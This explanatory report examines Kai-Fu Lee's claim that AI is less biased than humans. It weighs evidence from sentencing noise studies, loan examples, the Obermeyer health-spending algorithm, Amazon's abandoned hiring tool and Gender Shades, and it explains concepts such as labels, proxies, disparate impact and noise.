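# Are AI Systems Less Biased Than Humans? Kai-Fu Lee's Claim and the Evidence

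## What Kai-Fu Lee said and what "bias" means

Banks, employers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and who stays in jail before trial. Loan officers, recruiters and judges used to make those decisions without such help, often unfairly. Researchers disagree about whether the software treats people more evenly than these professionals do or just repeats their habits. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and technology investor, has said bluntly that the bias is in the people.

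Lee has a bachelor's degree from Columbia University and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, according to *AI and Our Future* (2021), a UCSB notice for one of his talks. His early research was on speech recognition, and the notes for *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), an interview on the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, describe him as a pioneer of machine learning in that field. He later held senior posts at SGI, Apple and Microsoft, then ran Google's business in China. In 2009 he founded Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm with funds of about US$2 billion, according to the Milken Institute's undated profile, *Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*. He still chairs the firm, and he also founded and runs 01.AI, an AI company, according to his Peking University biography.

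### The statements

"AI isn't biased, humans are" is the title of an undated Sunday Times podcast episode, *Kai Fu Lee*, in which the newspaper's technology correspondent interviews Lee. The wording may be Lee's own or an editor's compression of a longer answer. The episode page lists the discussion of bias as running from 26:10 to 30:40. That is only about four and a half minutes, which is a reason to read the title alongside what Lee has said at greater length.

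In May 2022, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Lee's essay *The Real Story of AI*, which draws on *AI 2041*, a book of short stories about the near future that he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan. In the essay, Lee (2022) makes a more specific claim, that AI is "outperforming judges in fair and consistent sentencing". He presents this as something AI already does, but the phrase doesn't specify which courts he means or how anyone measured fairness there.

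It also combines consistency and fairness, which don't always occur together. Sentencing is consistent if two defendants with the same record and offence get the same sentence, whichever judge they face and on whatever day. It is fair only if defendants of one race or sex don't get longer sentences than comparable defendants of another. A program that added a year to the sentence of everybody from a certain neighbourhood would be consistent but could still be unfair. Legal figures in China have been more cautious than Lee: the legal scholar Shi urged that AI serve judges only as an "assistant" in sentencing, and in March 2026 the country's top judge told the legislature that court AI must stay "assistive", as reported in Caixin's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

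Lee was more careful in a September interview, The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Kai-Fu Lee* (2021). Harbinger asked whether an AI system trained mostly on Chinese people might be biased against Indians. Lee answered that a company with global ambitions has to gather data globally or its product won't work. He then cited a hiring tool at a large US company that became biased against women because men were overrepresented in its training data. Lee said developers who want fair AI must balance the data, or the bias becomes "inherent".

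That is hard to reconcile with the slogan taken literally. A tool that marks women down is biased in the ordinary sense of the word, whoever caused it. Lee seems to believe that the bias comes from the engineers and the data they picked, and that engineers can therefore fix it. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, he proposed that companies teach their AI engineers that fairness is part of the job, and that watchdogs and social media keep up pressure on firms that misbehave. He also proposed software that would scan the data each time someone trains a system and warn of gaps, much as a compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) warns of likely bugs. Lee expected these measures to solve most of the problems, though some would "undoubtedly" remain.

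In the same interview, Lee was wary of cleaning up data too eagerly. He argued that people who "play God" by deciding what an AI system may see leave it with less data, which makes it weaker. He would give a credit model nearly everything on an applicant's phone, including battery level and home address, and let it learn what matters. This is compatible with his advice on balancing data if balancing means collecting more data about the people who are missing. The two conflict when the problem is data that is plentiful, predictive and unfair. Lee allowed for that case only by saying that developers might throw out material that is "really contaminating".

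Lee made similar proposals to other audiences that year. Gordon (2021), in *Employees may need to keep up ‘the pretense of working’*, reported from an online event where Lee called for regular measurement of companies' AI ethics, tools that detect possible bias, and an oath for AI engineers like the one doctors take. In GZERO World's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, an interview about *AI 2041*, he suggested that governments audit a small share of companies' AI systems, as tax authorities do with taxpayers, so that the rest comply for fear of being audited. One offence he had in mind was "knowingly creating a system that is biased". The word "knowingly" would exempt many people, including an engineer who never checks how a system treats women and so doesn't know that it treats them badly. Nothing in Lee's account of the hiring tool suggests that anyone set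 out to exclude women.

A bias is easier to find when somebody can explain why a decision was made. Lee concedes that the true reason for an AI decision is an equation with hundreds or thousands of variables that no human can follow, but he thinks the system can simplify it. It could give a rejected borrower the five factors that counted most, such as a low income, too short a time at the current address or a job that is too new. Lee told The Jordan Harbinger Show that people explain their own decisions no better than this. A driver who has run into a house will offer all kinds of reasons and may leave out that he drank too much. Lee expected AI's explanations to be no worse than people's and probably better, and he was sure that developers would solve the problem.

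The comparison has some merit. People often misjudge their own motives, and a loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent is unlikely to write that in the file. But Lee was describing a future ability. He told GZERO World that current systems could not explain why they showed a person a given video, and that research would make an "approximate" explanation possible. Even an accurate explanation can fail to reveal bias. If a bank tells a woman that it refused her a loan because she moved house recently, that may be exactly what decided the outcome, but she still can't tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men who are just as likely to repay. To find that out, someone has to compare a large number of decisions.

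### Lee's business interests

Lee makes money from the spread of AI, including in lending. In a Council on Foreign Relations talk from around 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he called AI his firm's biggest area of investment. He said one company it had funded has a phone app that decides on a loan in about two seconds, using what the applicant types and data from the phone. If such apps spread, he said, bank loan officers will lose their jobs. He also said that banks became more open to buying AI software after the Chinese government published a national AI plan, and that his portfolio companies sold a lot more as a result. So when Lee compares AI with human decision-makers, he is partly comparing a product he has funded with the people it would replace.

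This doesn't make him wrong, but it does suggest giving his concessions more weight than his promotional claims. His remarks about inherent bias, audits and leftover problems are sizable concessions for an investor in his position. The loan app is weak evidence for the slogan. Lee measured its success by its default rate (the share of borrowers who fail to repay), which was much lower than the banks'. A lender can reach a low default rate by picking borrowers well, or by turning away everyone who looks slightly doubtful, including many who would have repaid. Neither method guarantees anything about how the app treats women compared with men, or one ethnic group compared with another.

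### One loan application

An invented case can introduce most of the vocabulary used in this research. A 31-year-old woman asks a bank for an $8,000 loan. She has had the same job for three years and moved to a new flat ten months ago.

Suppose the bank uses a *trained model*, a program whose decision rule is fitted to past examples instead of written by a programmer. The bank gives the program records of 50,000 old loans, each showing what the bank knew when the customer applied and what happened afterwards. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. People still choose the goal, which Lee compares to a knob. A lender can set it to a low default rate, as a social media company can set it to minutes spent on the site.

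The *label* is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. For the bank, the natural label is whether the customer repaid, but this exists only for people who got a loan. The bank could instead use its loan officers' past decisions to approve or refuse applicants. The model would then learn to imitate the officers, and if they were harder on women, it would tend to be harder on women too. A tool that only counted men and women in the training data would miss this, because the numbers could be equal.

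For the woman in the example, the model produces a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely she is to default. (Courts also use risk scores, to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date.) Suppose hers is 12 percent, meaning the model predicts that 12 out of 100 applicants with her score will default. The bank refuses anyone above 10 percent, so it refuses her. The bank's managers chose that cutoff, and they could have set it at 15 percent and lent her the money.

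She belongs to several *protected groups*, which are groups defined by a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating someone differently because of such a trait. It would be disparate treatment if a loan officer rejected her because of a belief that women are bad with money, or if the model used sex as an input and would have approved the same application had it listed her as male.

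*Disparate impact*, which is harder to spot, occurs when a rule never mentions the protected trait but burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Imagine that the bank requires a full year at the current address, and that women among its customers move more often than men. More women than men will then fail the test. The bank has a defence if a recent move strongly predicts whether a customer will repay, but if it predicts almost nothing, the rule counts as disparate impact. Time at an address would also be a *proxy* here, an input that carries information about a protected trait although the trait is missing from the data.

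All of this counts as *bias*, which in this report means a systematic difference in how members of different groups are treated or judged. The definition covers results and patterns and doesn't require hostility or a mind, so a model can be biased just as a loan officer can. *Noise* is a separate defect. It is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, whatever its direction. For example, one officer might approve the woman's file on Monday and a colleague might refuse the identical file on Tuesday. A risk-scoring program will normally give the same file the same score every time. This consistency is a real advantage over tired people, but a low-noise lender can be as biased as any other.

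Researchers have two main ways of finding out who is biased and by how much. In an *audit study*, they send out matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. For example, they might send the same loan application to 200 lenders under the name Emily and to 200 others under the name Michael. If Michael gets more approvals than chance would explain, the difference is due to the name. A *human baseline* is the set of decisions people make on the same cases the machine decides. Without one, a finding that a model refuses women more often than men doesn't show whether the model is more biased than the loan officers it replaced, who may have refused even more women.

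A *language model*, such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text. A bank could paste the woman's application into one and ask whether to lend. Unless the bank trains it further, the model has not learned from the bank's loans, and any associations it has between women and money come from its training text. In 2021, a year before chatbots became a mass product, Lee told The Jordan Harbinger Show that this kind of system is trained on all the text its makers can find. Asked what to keep out of that text, he warned that a system trained only on content by men would miss women's point of view. But most of his examples of biased or unbiased decisions concern models built for a single task, such as credit or hiring, and a finding about one kind of system may not hold for the other.

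### Three claims in one slogan

Applied to the loan, "AI isn't biased, humans are" contains at least three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

One claim is that AI has no bias of its own. This can be a statement about where bias comes from. Lee writes in the Caixin essay that AI, like most technologies, is inherently neither good nor evil, and people chose a lending model's data, label and cutoff. In this sense the claim is close to true by definition, but it is of little use to a woman who was denied a loan. Bias also doesn't have to come from human prejudice. If the bank had few female customers in the past, the model may predict less accurately for women even if nobody involved was prejudiced. The claim can also be a statement about results, meaning that the model's decisions show no systematic difference between groups. Lee's own hiring example is enough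 to refute that as a general rule.

Another claim is that AI decisions are less biased than human ones. Lee makes this claim about sentencing, and testing it requires measurement. Suppose the bank knew which applicants would repay. Among those applicants, its officers approve 80 percent of the men and 68 percent of the women, a gap of 12 percentage points. The model approves 82 percent of the men and 77 percent of the women, a gap of 5 points. By this measure the model is biased, but less so than the officers. A woman who would repay has better odds with the model, even though the slogan is false as stated. At a second bank, where the officers' gap is only 3 points, the same model with the same 5-point gap would be more biased than the officers. The comparison depends on the model, the people and the cases, so a result from one bank or one court can't settle it for all of them.

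The last claim is that bias in AI is easier to correct. Lee comes nearest to arguing for it when he talks about balanced data and warning tools. A worse model might start with a gap of 15 points. If its engineers notice, collect more data on women and retrain it, they might cut the gap to 4 points, while a training course for the bank's officers cuts theirs from 12 points to 11. The model would then be less biased than the officers, although it started out more biased. But the repair requires engineers who measure the gap and a bank willing to pay for the work. Lee attaches the same condition when he says that most of the problem can go away "with some efforts". If the bank skips the check, the 15-point gap remains, and the same biased model assesses every woman who applies for a loan.

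## The case that machines are less biased than people

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a claim close to Lee's. At a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation on July 22, 2025, the economist Anil Kashyap asked him about credit scoring and what he would tell people who fear that AI will pick up patterns nobody wants it to act on. Altman answered that "humans are quite biased" and that AIs are "dispassionate and unemotional", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He thought that AI, "correctly built", could become "a significant debiasing force in many industries", and said he hadn't expected this from the way people used to build AI.

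Altman began that answer by calling the subject "deeply outside my area of expertise", and he cited no measurements. He also had a commercial interest, having told the same audience that Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York were major partners of his company. A few academics, writing mostly before ChatGPT existed, have made fuller arguments, including the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the law professor Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They make four points: a model has no motives of its own, it applies one rule to everybody, anyone with access can test it on altered cases, and its owner can change it.

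### No grudges and no bad days

A manager who dislikes working with women will hire one only if she is enough better than the available men to make up for it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) use this idea, which comes from the economist Gary Becker, to explain why such a manager ranks some less productive men above some more productive women. An algorithm, they write, has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives". One built to predict sales ranks applicants by their predicted sales.

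People can also discriminate without knowing it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments in which bystanders were less likely to help a stranger when other people were around, but afterwards denied that the others had made a difference. A manager who says that an applicant's sex played no part may be equally sincere and mistaken. In another experiment they describe, white students interviewing job applicants sat closer to the white applicants and talked to them longer. When interviewers later gave randomly chosen subjects the colder treatment, observers rated those subjects' answers as worse. A biased interviewer can therefore cause the poor interview that seems to justify the bias, whereas a model that works from an application form can't affect an applicant's answers in this way.

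Then there are bad days. Mood, fatigue and even the weather affect judges' decisions, though the effects are "modest", as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) put it in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*

All this seems right, but it covers only the finished program. Altman's word "dispassionate" is true of nearly any software, including badly built software. People still choose the label and the past cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the people who build algorithms the "Achilles' heel" of algorithms. For example, if a police department picks arrests as the label, the program will favour recruits who are likely to make many arrests over recruits who would get on well with residents.

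### One rule for everyone

Kahneman and colleagues illustrate bias and noise with a bathroom scale, which is biased if it reads too high on average and noisy if the reading changes each time you step on it. They use "bias" to mean any predictable error, such as sales forecasts that are always too optimistic, and not only differences between groups.

Noise is easier to measure than bias. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine looking at a shooting target from behind, where you can't see the bullseye. You can see how widely the shots scatter, but you can't tell whether they are off centre. Similarly, a researcher can give one case to many judges and measure how much their sentences differ without knowing which sentence is right.

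For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 US federal judges in autumn 1979 and asked them for sentences in 16 invented cases. Each case consisted of seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, and whether the offender had pleaded guilty. The main results cover 208 judges, whose average prison term was seven years. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the sentences that two randomly chosen judges gave for the same case would differ by more than 3.5 years on average.

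Clancy and colleagues also worked out where the variation in prison terms came from. The facts of the case explained 45 percent of it. Differences in judges' overall harshness explained 21 percent, and differences in how they reacted to particular facts, above all whether the crime was robbery or fraud, explained about another 23 percent. Differences between judges therefore explained about 44 percent in total, nearly as much as the facts of the case.

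It is less clear how far this applies to real courtrooms. Kahneman and colleagues say that noise there is "surely only worse", because real cases are more complex. Clancy and colleagues were more careful, treating their figures as indicators only. They allowed that judges given more than seven facts might agree more, but also cited research suggesting that such decisions rest on about five factors. In newer research described by the University of Cambridge, candidates taking a judicial exam in Poland disagreed even with a court file of more than 100 pages to work from. For the same offender, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent actual prison and 5 percent a fine. These candidates were at the start of their careers, so experienced judges might agree more.

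Records of real decisions also show large differences between judges. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a Syracuse University analysis of data up to December 2020, found median sentencing differences between judges of 16 months or more in half of US federal courthouses. Some of that may reflect differences in the cases they heard. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases that deals with this problem because the cases were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent.

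Sunstein (2022) writes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms "eliminate noise" and, to the extent that they do, "prevent unequal treatment". This is true for two people with identical files, but eliminating noise does not prevent unequal treatment between groups.

### A bank with ten loan officers

Suppose a bank assigns applicants at random to ten loan officers. The applicants come from two groups, A and B, which are equally large and equally likely to repay. Five officers approve 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, and the other five do the reverse. Each group has a 60 percent approval rate across the bank, so the average gap is zero. But an applicant's chance of approval is 70 percent with half of the officers and 50 percent with the other half. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point about a company where some recruiters favour men and others favour women. Its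 hiring could be unbiased overall and still include many bad choices.

The bank now replaces the officers with a model that always approves 65 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B. This removes the noise, because an applicant's result no longer depends on which officer reviews the application. But it also creates a steady gap of 10 percentage points between the groups. Of every 1,000 applicants from group B, 550 now get a loan, down from 600, and group A gains the 50 loans that group B lost.

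The model is less biased than any one of the ten officers it replaced, since each had a gap of 20 points in one direction or the other, but it is more biased than the ten of them together. Two researchers using the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one compared the model with individual officers and the other compared it with the bank's totals.

The result also depends on the officers splitting evenly, which real officers may not do. If most of them lean towards group A, their biases no longer cancel out:

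| Who decides | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, five favouring each group | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Officers, seven favouring A and three B | 64% | 56% | 8 points |
| Officers, eight favouring A and two B | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Model | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

The model is more consistent than the officers at both banks, but it is fairer only if eight officers favour group A, and less fair if seven do. Nobody can identify the bank from the amount of noise alone, so studies of noise can't show that machines would treat groups more evenly. For example, the seven facts on each card in the 1981 sentencing study did not include race or sex, so we can't tell from its results whether judges treat black and white defendants, or men and women, differently.

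### Testing on altered cases

The model's consistent gap at least shows up in the bank's totals. The officers' opposite biases cancel out there, so an auditor would find them only by sorting the files by officer. Kleinberg and colleagues base their main argument on this kind of advantage, claiming that discrimination will be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision, provided the law requires the right records.

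They admit that reading the code won't reveal what a complicated model will do. An auditor has to run it, and can run it as often as needed. In the earlier example, the bank refused a woman because her predicted risk of default was 12 percent and the cutoff was 10. Suppose the auditor changes her sex to male, runs the program again, and the score stays at 12 percent. The auditor then changes her time at the current address from ten months to thirteen, and the score drops to 9 percent. The bank now knows that she was refused because she had moved recently, and it can repeat the test on thousands of other files. A loan officer can't reconsider her application as though she were a man, and may not know what the answer would have been.

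Discrimination by people can be hard to prove in court. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a black prisoner on death row in Georgia showed that death sentences were more common when the offender was black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the statistics didn't prove discrimination in his own case. A similar problem can arise in hiring. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, there may be no rejected applicant who closely matches somebody it hired. With a hiring model, an investigator can make up as many applicants as needed and have the model score them.

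Swapping one field will catch a model that uses sex directly, but it can miss one that uses a proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a model may do this even when sex is not among its inputs. To detect a proxy, an auditor has to compare results across groups and examine how the builders chose the label, the inputs and the past cases. Kleinberg and colleagues show how to divide a gap between groups among these choices. Whatever remains reflects differences that arose before anyone applied, such as worse schools.

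Mullainathan has tested both people and software for bias. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he recalls an audit study, run with the economist Marianne Bertrand, that found employers preferred white-sounding names. The two spent months faxing fictitious résumés and setting up phone numbers with voice mail. Years later, he and three other colleagues studied a program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. That work amounted to asking the program "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times.

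The program rated black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients because its builders had measured sickness by health spending, and society spends less on black patients. Removing this bias would have more than doubled the number of black patients who got extra help. Mullainathan's best example of how easy machine bias is to find also shows that a program with no feelings about anybody can treat people unfairly on a huge scale.

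He and his colleagues could test it because they had the data. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now unless rules require firms to store training data and open it to examination. Some firms, such as those in online advertising, retrain their models constantly and may keep too little to reconstruct what a model did last month.

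### Fixing what the tests find

The audit study of employers showed bias on average but didn't show which firms were at fault. Mullainathan says that training people to overcome implicit bias has a "modest impact at best". By contrast, he and his colleagues built a prototype that would fix the fault in the health program, and so did the manufacturer. They also offered health systems free help building an unbiased replacement, and many accepted.

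Mullainathan compares this with a family photograph from his childhood, taken shortly after the family came to Los Angeles from India. Their faces were barely visible because the equipment was calibrated for white skin. He writes that such a camera is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The comparison is persuasive about the difficulty of the repair, but it leaves open who will check algorithms for bias. Mullainathan's optimism depends on "proper regulation", including a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and he said in 2019 that the United States lacked such regulation.

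Altman's remedy is much simpler. He told the bankers that a user can instruct a language model to ignore certain facts and that it will generally comply. Even if it does, this can be the wrong repair. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict students' grades. Suppose teachers write weaker letters for black students than their ability deserves. Only a model with race among its inputs can pick up that these students go on to do better than their letters suggest, and adjust the prediction. An instruction to ignore race would leave the teachers' bias in place. (Using race this way may run into discrimination law, and the authors say the legal answer isn't entirely clear.)

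The academic case may not cover the language models Altman was talking about. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse screening programs trained to predict one outcome, and they say other kinds of algorithm need a separate analysis.

### Already fairer, or only fixable

Some proponents say that machines already have this advantage. Lee says that AI is outperforming judges. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein writes that an algorithm did better than judges in a study of New York bail decisions because "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy". But the main bias he means is that judges give too much weight to the current charge. A judge could make that mistake equally often with defendants of every race, so correcting it wouldn't necessarily narrow any gap between groups.

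Others, including Mullainathan and Kleinberg, claim only that machines can be made fairer. So does Altman, if one takes "correctly built" seriously. Sunstein is also more guarded in his 2022 article than in his later one. He says that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination and places his hopes in "properly constructed" ones.

To show that machines are already fairer, a researcher has to compare a system in actual use with people deciding the same or comparable cases, and measure the gap between groups the same way for both. Simulations that run a model on old cases are weaker evidence, because they show what would have happened if everyone had followed the model, and judges and loan officers often don't. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, a reply to Sunstein, Mills (2023) accepts most of the theory but objects that empirical and technical problems need more attention. That objection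 seems fair when applied to any claim that machines are already less biased.

The more modest claim, that AI can be less biased than people if it is built correctly, needs less evidence but is harder to refute. Whenever someone finds a biased system, the claim's defenders can say it wasn't built correctly. To make the claim testable, they would have to define correct building in advance, then show that systems built that way have smaller gaps than people do on new cases. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sendhil Mullainathan Says AI Can Counter Human Biases*, Mullainathan predicts that within ten years builders will know enough about bias to fix it, and that only their intentions will then be in doubt. If he is right, the evidence to look for is how many companies test their systems for bias, and how many of those that find it pay to fix it.

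## The case that machines repeat human bias

Lee blames people for biased AI, and so do most of the researchers who disagree with him. "Algorithms don't become biased on their own – they learn that from us," writes the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher in *AI isn’t dangerous, but human bias is*. Lee finds this reassuring because people can correct what they put in, but his critics worry that a program trained on a biased bank's records can repeat that bias long after the prejudiced loan officers have left.

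The best-known paper arguing that machines can repeat human bias is *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst first posted in 2014 and published in a law review in 2016. They write that an algorithm is "only as good as the data it works with". The data may contain the prejudices of earlier decision-makers, or may describe a society in which some groups are worse off. Usually nobody intends the resulting bias, which makes it hard to trace and to explain to a court.

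In testimony to the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Barocas and Selbst commended employers who use data to fight discrimination and agreed that formal procedures leave less room for individual prejudice. But they called it "dangerously naïve" to believe that this happens automatically. They said some models are "not good enough" and predict badly for certain groups, while others are "too good" and predict accurately because the world is already unequal. Courts may treat a faulty model as a case of disparate impact, but they will probably accept an accurate one as justified, however much past discrimination its predictions reflect.

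Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who later wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful models, agreed about the law. In a mathbabe post about the paper, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), she asked whether existing law could handle such cases and replied that "the short answer is no". The sociologist Ruha Benjamin puts more weight on how objective technology appears. Her book *Race After Technology* (2019) uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South, for technology that reproduces old inequalities while seeming more objective than the people it replaces. If she is right, a biased score can do more damage than an equally biased clerk, because fewer people will question it.

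### Spending as a measure of sickness

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra nursing help to its sickest patients, and it measures sickness by using a program to predict each patient's medical bills for the coming year. Patients in group A spend $1,000 per illness. Patients in group B spend $700, because they have more trouble getting to a doctor. If the hospital offers the help to patients with predicted bills of at least $7,000, a patient in group A qualifies with seven illnesses, but a patient in group B needs ten. A patient in group B with nine illnesses has predicted bills of $6,300 and doesn't qualify.

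The program in this example predicts everybody's bills perfectly. More records from group B would only confirm the $700 figure, so Lee's advice to balance the data wouldn't help. The hospital has to change the label. If the program predicts the number of illnesses instead of bills, and the hospital sets the cutoff at eight, the same standard applies to both groups.

The program needs some input that separates the groups, such as last year's bills, but that input doesn't have to be group membership itself. If its only input were the number of illnesses, and the groups were the same size, it would predict $850 per illness for everyone, and both groups would qualify at nine illnesses.

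The health program Mullainathan helped investigate worked much like this. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 43,539 white and 6,079 black insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 percent. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

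Obermeyer and colleagues measured bias by comparing the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Other measures of bias can give different answers, as the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, showed.

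The program showed almost no racial bias when checked against cost, the label it was trained to predict. In the top 5 percent of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. In a commentary published alongside the study, Benjamin objected to the idea that black patients "cost less" and argued that the health system values them less.

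The most quoted result is a simulation. Starting from the patients whom the program selected automatically, 17.7 percent of whom were black, the team swapped healthier white patients for sicker black patients who had just missed out, until those at the margin were equally sick. The black share rose to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no program can know in advance. A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The team trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label:

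| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the scheme partly to save money.

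The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This is good evidence for Lee's view that engineers can repair biased AI. But his proposed warning tool, which looks for gaps in the data, would probably have missed the fault.

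### Amazon's hiring tool

Lee was almost certainly referring to Amazon when he spoke of a large US company whose hiring tool was biased against women. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, citing five people familiar with the project. The experimental tool gave applicants one to five stars. It drew on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's summary of the report (2018). It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges, according to Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*.

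This may not be entirely due to the data containing too many men, which is the usual explanation and the one Lee gave. If 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires 90 of the men and 10 of the women, both groups succeed at the same rate. A model trained to predict who gets hired would gain no accuracy by penalising the word "women's", even though men outnumber women nine to one. But if the company hires only four of the women and rejects six who were just as good as the men it hired, the word becomes associated with rejection, and the model penalises it. Adding 800 more women to balance the data would not remove the penalty if they were also hired at a rate of 4 percent.

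A shortage of women on staff could be enough to bias the tool if it scored résumés by how closely they resembled those of existing employees, as Goodman's account suggests. It is unclear from press reports what Amazon trained the tool to predict. Barocas and Selbst warn about both underrepresentation and prejudiced past decisions. They say that if an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, a computer trained to match those decisions can learn to reject them too.

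Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the program to treat the offending terms as neutral, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. It abandoned the project by early 2017 because it couldn't rule out that the program would find other ways to discriminate. That fear was reasonable, since the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were common on male engineers' résumés, according to a 2024 American Bar Association article. Bias may not have been the only reason. Arab News (2018), in its version of the Reuters story, reports that the tool was returning results almost at random.

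The hospital program was easier to repair than Amazon's because the hospital could replace bills with a better label, the diagnoses it already had on file. Amazon would have needed to know how the women it rejected would have done in the job, and nobody has that record. Barocas and Selbst argue more generally that when past discrimination has shaped the data, there is often no obvious way to adjust them.

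### Too few faces

Lee's remedy best suits models trained on too few examples of some group of people. The standard example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people as male or female from photographs. The programs were wrong about 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men and as much as 35 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, according to the American Bar Association article. Several early systems also misread the faces of Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams, in some cases labelling them as male.

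Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training photographs, so a lack of dark-skinned women in them is a likely but unproven explanation. Later results give it some support. When Buolamwini and another researcher, Deborah Raji, retested the same companies' products, errors on darker-skinned women had dropped sharply. But products from two companies left out of the first study still did badly on that group, so publicity may have mattered as much as technical difficulty. The American Bar Association article cites research by the US standards institute NIST to say that face recognition has improved substantially, but recognising who somebody is is a different task from guessing their sex, and a program can be good at only one of them. The 35 percent figure describes products from 2018 or before, so it would be wrong to quote it as current.

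A shortage of examples can do harm even when the few examples are accurate. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer with many successful young employees and a few successful older ones, whose qualifications are different. A model fitted to these records will mostly learn what distinguishes good young employees. Collecting more detail about older applicants costs money, while every application already includes the name of a university for free. Some companies have paid for richer data, and Barocas and Selbst report that these companies' tools found skilled people whom others overlooked and made workforces more diverse. This supports Lee's claim, at least where an employer thinks the extra data is worth buying.

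### Battery levels and addresses

More data can also reintroduce a trait that developers removed. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that SmartFinance, a loan company backed by Lee's firm, used as many as 1,200 data points from an applicant's phone. China Daily (2017) reported that Yongqianbao, a lender also backed by Lee's firm, claimed to have found more than 1,200 "weak features" correlated with willingness and ability to repay. Lee told The Jordan Harbinger Show that the link between battery level and credit was "probably" 51 percent, "slightly better than useless", and that the AI would give it a correspondingly small weight.

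Lenders want many weak clues because together they predict repayment better than any one does alone, but combining them can also predict sex or ethnicity. Suppose that men and women are equally common and that 1,200 independent facts about a phone each point to the owner's sex correctly 51 percent of the time. A program that guesses the sex most of the facts point to will be right about 76 percent of the time. Real phone data overlap a great deal, so the true figure for facts this weak would be lower, but some facts, such as which apps a person uses, are probably right much more often than 51 percent of the time.

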